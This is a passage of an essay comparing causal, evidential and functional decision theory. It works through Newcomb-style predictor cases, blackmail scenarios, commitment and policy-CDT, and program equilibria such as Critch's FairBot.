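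This reasoning protects him only from a seller who predicts his choice by modeling his reasoning. Suppose she instead relies on having noticed that right-handed customers tend to take the box on the right, and he doesn't know what she bases her predictions on. He thinks the boxes are equally likely to be full and chooses by habit, so she is still right 75% of the time. But her forecast doesn't depend on the output of his decision procedure, so FDT holds its probability fixed, as CDT does. He therefore expects to gain $0.50 from either box and buys one, while a follower of EDT still declines. (This case is inferred from FDT's rules, not taken from a published example.) The forum post *Defending Functional Decision Theory* applies the same reasoning to William MacAskill's similar version of Newcomb's problem. In that version, someone decides whether to fill the opaque box by looking at a physical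 trait that tends to cause one-boxing, and according to the post, FDT recommends taking both boxes.

### A coin and a mountain

The averaging that leads the buyer to buy can also lead a follower of CDT to refuse a bargain. Soares and Levinstein illustrate this with Ahmed's example. A man in Damascus values his life at $1,000, can travel to Aleppo for free and knows that Death predicts his movements perfectly. A stranger offers him, for $1, a coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Without the coin he is certain to die, but if he lets it decide where he goes, he has a 50% chance of surviving, so the deal is worth ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499.

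Under CDT, the values of the two cities add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more, and the agent turns the coin down. Under EDT and FDT, each city is worth nothing, so both theories recommend the coin. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that most causal theorists would not agree that CDT gets this case wrong.

Soares and Levinstein then add a mountain. The man can stay, go to Aleppo or climb Olympus, with these payoffs:

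| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| He goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| He stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| He climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Either city pays more than the mountain wherever Death is. Causal dominance therefore rules out climbing, as does the worst-case rule that made the buyer decline. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he gets $500 if he climbs and nothing if he goes to either city. EDT and FDT recommend climbing. A causal theorist can say, as Lewis said about Newcomb's problem, that anyone who climbs gives up $500 he could have had by going elsewhere, but in this case nobody who goes elsewhere gets that $500.

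### What if the procedure gave another answer?

A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If FDT outputs "decline" in the Adversarial Offer, there is no possible world in which it outputs "buy box 1", just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is 7000. Yet the second step requires working out what would follow if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general way of doing this. Their formula assumes that a diagram of what depends on the output is already available, and they call deriving such diagrams from observation perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that they also need an account of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together, because most predictors only approximate the people they predict.

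Schwarz doubts that the problem is merely technical. Mathematicians who suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT told the buyer to take box 1, the box would be both empty and full. Schwarz also asks what happens to FDT's answers to other problems when we suppose a different answer to this one. If they may change too, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

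Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about the possibility that an unproved conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its denial is presumably impossible. This example supports similar reasoning by an agent who has not yet worked out what he will do. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want him to compare outputs when he is almost certain which one his procedure will give. The example gives less support there, because mathematicians have no agreed way to say what would be true if a conjecture they had proved were false.

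MacAskill also objects that whether a predictor runs the agent's procedure is a matter of interpretation, and so is whether functional decision theory recommends one box or two. His example is a foreign calculator that shows "−4" for 2 + 2. It computes a different function from an ordinary calculator if the minus sign means there what it means here, but the same function if people there use the sign for positive numbers. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* quotes this objection and replies that the foreign machine must work out 4 in order to show −4, so both machines depend on the same underlying function. One commenter asked why the dependence shouldn't run the other way.

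None of this casts doubt on FDT's advice about the seller. Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". If the buyer is the kind of agent who takes box 1, the seller probably predicted that he would, so buying still loses him 25 cents on average.

### What EDT costs its followers

Agents who follow EDT do poorly with other predictors. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a predictor who is 99% accurate puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box after seeing both boxes full. EDT recommends taking both boxes once the agent has seen the million, so the predictor usually leaves the second box empty.

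Before he looks, a follower of EDT would like to be a different sort of person. Someone who takes one box when both are full, and both boxes otherwise, averages

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

while someone who always takes both averages

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

He would therefore pay up to $979,010 to commit himself to leaving the $1,000, provided the predictor foresees such commitments as accurately as choices. He would pay even if she had already filled the boxes, because committing himself would be evidence that the million is there.

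XOR Blackmail costs followers of EDT money in a way that other people have a motive to arrange. It is a household version of the Evidential Blackmail case, and takes its name from the logical term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether it is true and sends him a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these things holds:

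- there are no termites, and he will pay when he gets the letter
- there are termites, and he will not pay when he gets the letter

He knows this rule, and the letter arrives. As in the earlier case, EDT recommends paying because that would be evidence of good news, although the payment does nothing about termites. Suppose 1% of houses have them. Homeowners who would pay then lose an average of

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

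and those who would refuse lose

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The predictor makes $990 on average from each homeowner who would pay, far more than the seller makes from a CDT follower at $1 a box.

Like CDT, FDT recommends refusing. A procedure that output "pay" would change when the homeowner gets letters but not whether he has termites, so he would lose the extra $990 for nothing.

An evidentialist can reply that among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. The same restricted comparison also defends EDT in Weatherson's coin game. But a critic who counts the buyer's average loss against CDT can hardly be satisfied with this reply, because the homeowner, like the buyer, could have kept his money and gives it to someone who set up the deal because she knew which theory he followed.

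### Refusing to pay a blackmailer who has already struck

FDT avoids these losses by having an agent compare acts without using everything he has seen. When he faces two full transparent boxes, he asks what his procedure should output for that input. If it outputs "one box", he expects about $990,010, and if it outputs "both", about $11,000. So he takes only the $1 million and leaves the $1,000, though he can see both.

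Yudkowsky and Soares defend this with a story of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is in the city, paying is irrational under both CDT and EDT, so she leaves behind people who follow either theory. The payoffs have the same structure as in the transparent boxes, with the man's life in place of the million, yet many people who would take both boxes think he should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because the desert story is vivid and has moral overtones.

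MacAskill replies with a case in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn him to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion put the bomb there because she expected him to take the right box, and she left a note saying so. Under FDT, he should take the left box. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* argues that this is correct, because people who would take the left box save $100 and almost never find a bomb in it. If a life is valued at $1,000,000, as the post assumes, the expected cost of the rare mistake is a tiny fraction of a cent. But the agent knows that he is in the rare case. The post replies that he must not reason as if the prediction were fixed, whereas a causal theorist thinks he should.

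Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying $1 once to a highly reliable but fallible blackmailer, and knows that nothing like this will happen to him again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because avoiding the blackmail "isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

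The advice also depends on how often the blackmailer is wrong. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a victim who refuses to pay $1,000 loses $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09% of people who would refuse, being such a person costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. At 0.11%, it costs $1,100 and FDT recommends paying. The victim faces the same demand in both cases and would lose the same amount by refusing.

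### Do followers of FDT really do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT mainly by arguing that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who already face a blackmailer or can already see the million, followers of CDT do better. Followers of FDT do better only if one also considers which situations they tend to end up in.

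He thinks they can do worse even then, and gives an example he calls Procreation. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have children. A follower of CDT with such a father has no children and is happier.

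*Defending Functional Decision Theory* assumes that life is worth $1,000,000 without children and $100,000 with them, and that the father's choice matches FDT's advice 99% of the time. A son who follows FDT values having children at 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 and not having them at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A son who follows CDT treats his own existence as settled, so he compares $100,000 with $1,000,000. The post objects that the two sons face different problems, because only the FDT follower has a father who reasons as he does. If every father shared his son's decision procedure, followers of CDT would almost never be born. A commenter objected that anyone weighing this choice already exists.

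The complaint about different problems is reasonable, but two-boxers have long said the same about Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the opaque box for one-boxers and leaves it empty for two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares try to separate the cases by claiming success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Schwarz answers that a causal theorist won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no exact definition of fairness. Someone who punishes everybody who acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent would act is responding only to behaviour, but that agent always loses.

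Schwarz would rather change what agents want. If each of the two partners in crime cared as much about the other's sentence as about his own, he would count their combined years. Silence would bring 2 years instead of 8 if the other is silent, and 8 instead of 10 if the other confesses, so CDT would recommend silence. A proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than pay does not need FDT either. The post compares this to fixing a bad chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The comparison is fair with respect to the original question, because Schwarz's agents face a different problem from selfish ones. He describes how to build agents who prosper, but he still thinks that selfish twins should confess.

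Changing the buyer's desires would not reliably protect him either. If he disliked dealing with predictors as much as losing 60 cents, he could refuse the seller's offer of a $3 prize. But if the prize were $3.50, CDT would value the better box at 75 cents or more after subtracting the price, so he would buy it and lose 12.5 cents on average.

### Binding oneself before the prediction

A follower of CDT can get much of the benefit claimed for FDT by committing himself early enough. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied him, he would pay to bind himself to taking one box, but afterwards he would not. If the predictor is 90% accurate, he would pay up to $799,000, the difference between the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers.

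Timing matters in the same way with the seller. The buyer would commit to declining before she makes her prediction, but would commit to buying a box after she has made it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act as though one were bound. They also find it strange that, by CDT's own standard, its followers should stop using it in future problems of this kind. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this consequence. They can reply that binding oneself on Saturday affects what the seller does on Sunday, while acting on Tuesday as though one had been bound does not.

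### Following the plan one would have chosen

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT, which they call policy-CDT, for people who can't bind themselves. Someone who follows it evaluates whole plans in advance and then carries out the one he would have committed to. In the opt-out case, the plan of refusing both offers costs nothing and the plan of paying on Monday costs 20 cents, so he never pays and avoids the certain loss.

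Policy-CDT doesn't make the buyer richer. If he chooses his plan on Monday, the seller has already filled the boxes, so buying the better one looks at least 50 cents better than buying nothing. He therefore refuses to pay on Monday to avoid the offer, buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average. That is 5 cents more than an ordinary follower of CDT pays to avoid the offer. The one-stage offer involves only one decision, so he makes the same choice under policy-CDT as under CDT and buys a box.

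He would do better if he chose his plan before the seller made her prediction. But policy-CDT then needs a rule for how early the plan is chosen, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a natural one has odd results. Suppose he follows the plan he would have committed to just before his first decision. On Thursday he decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans his brain, and on Saturday he faces Newcomb's problem. A commitment made before Thursday's decision could still have influenced the scan, so he takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision comes on Saturday, after the scan, so he takes both.

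The same thing happens if the peppermint comes before the seller's prediction. The buyer declines to buy a box if somebody offered him a peppermint and buys one if nobody did. Oesterheld and Conitzer also can't say what policy-CDT should recommend when the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision, because it is unclear whether her choice and his belong to one plan.

He could avoid depending on peppermints by always asking what he would have committed to at the beginning of his life. He would then decline the seller's boxes, but he would also take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because a commitment made that early would have influenced the predictor. Policy-CDT applied this way would therefore not help a causal theorist who adopted it to keep two-boxing.

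### Programs that read each other

When computer programs play a game, a player's only decision can be which program to submit in advance. In the games Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

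One of Tennenholtz's programs, which Critch calls IsMeBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 2, and neither could do better by submitting something else. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, since adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes both defect.

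Critch's FairBot can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of it. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, although it might seem that each would wait for the other until its search ran out. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists failed to give a correct argument when he asked them what would happen.

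Two FairBots cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true provided it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. If there is a short enough proof that the two FairBots cooperate, both programs will find it and cooperate. The proof system can prove this conditional from their code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that they cooperate. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which real computers can search for.

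The payoffs for submitting various programs are as follows, assuming the searches are long enough:

| He submits | The other player submitted IsMeBot | The other player submitted FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| A program that always cooperates | 0 | 2 |
| A program that always defects | 1 | 1 |
| IsMeBot | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 |

CDT has no difficulty with this choice. The player can't influence which program the other person submits, but he can influence what it does, because it reads his code. If he is confident that the other player has submitted FairBot, CDT tells him to submit a program that cooperates with it. (If he expected a program that always cooperates, CDT would tell him to submit one that defects.)

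The dispute begins once the programs are running. Suppose two FairBots on separate computers are about to print their answers at the same moment. Neither output affects the other, so by causal reasoning the first would get 3 instead of 2 by printing "defect". Critch considers this reasoning misplaced, because no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. A causal theorist can answer that FairBot only searches for proofs and never compares payoffs, so its success doesn't show how an agent who does compare them should choose.

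Schwarz denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions. To consider taking one box, a two-boxer imagines that his procedure recommends one box and that the predictor has made a mistake. That works if the predictor is fallible, but not if an opponent has correctly proved what the program will print. The program then can't print anything else unless the machine malfunctions, and a malfunction isn't a choice, so CDT's supposition seems to be as impossible as FDT's.

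Suppose the buyer instead sends a deterministic program to shop for him, and the seller reads its code before she fills the boxes. Any program that buys a box will find it empty and lose $1, so under CDT he should send one that declines. A program that followed CDT would buy a box, because by then it could no longer affect the contents. As with the twin programs, a causal theorist has to call the purchase rational, even though the program's owner would have paid up to a dollar to prevent it.
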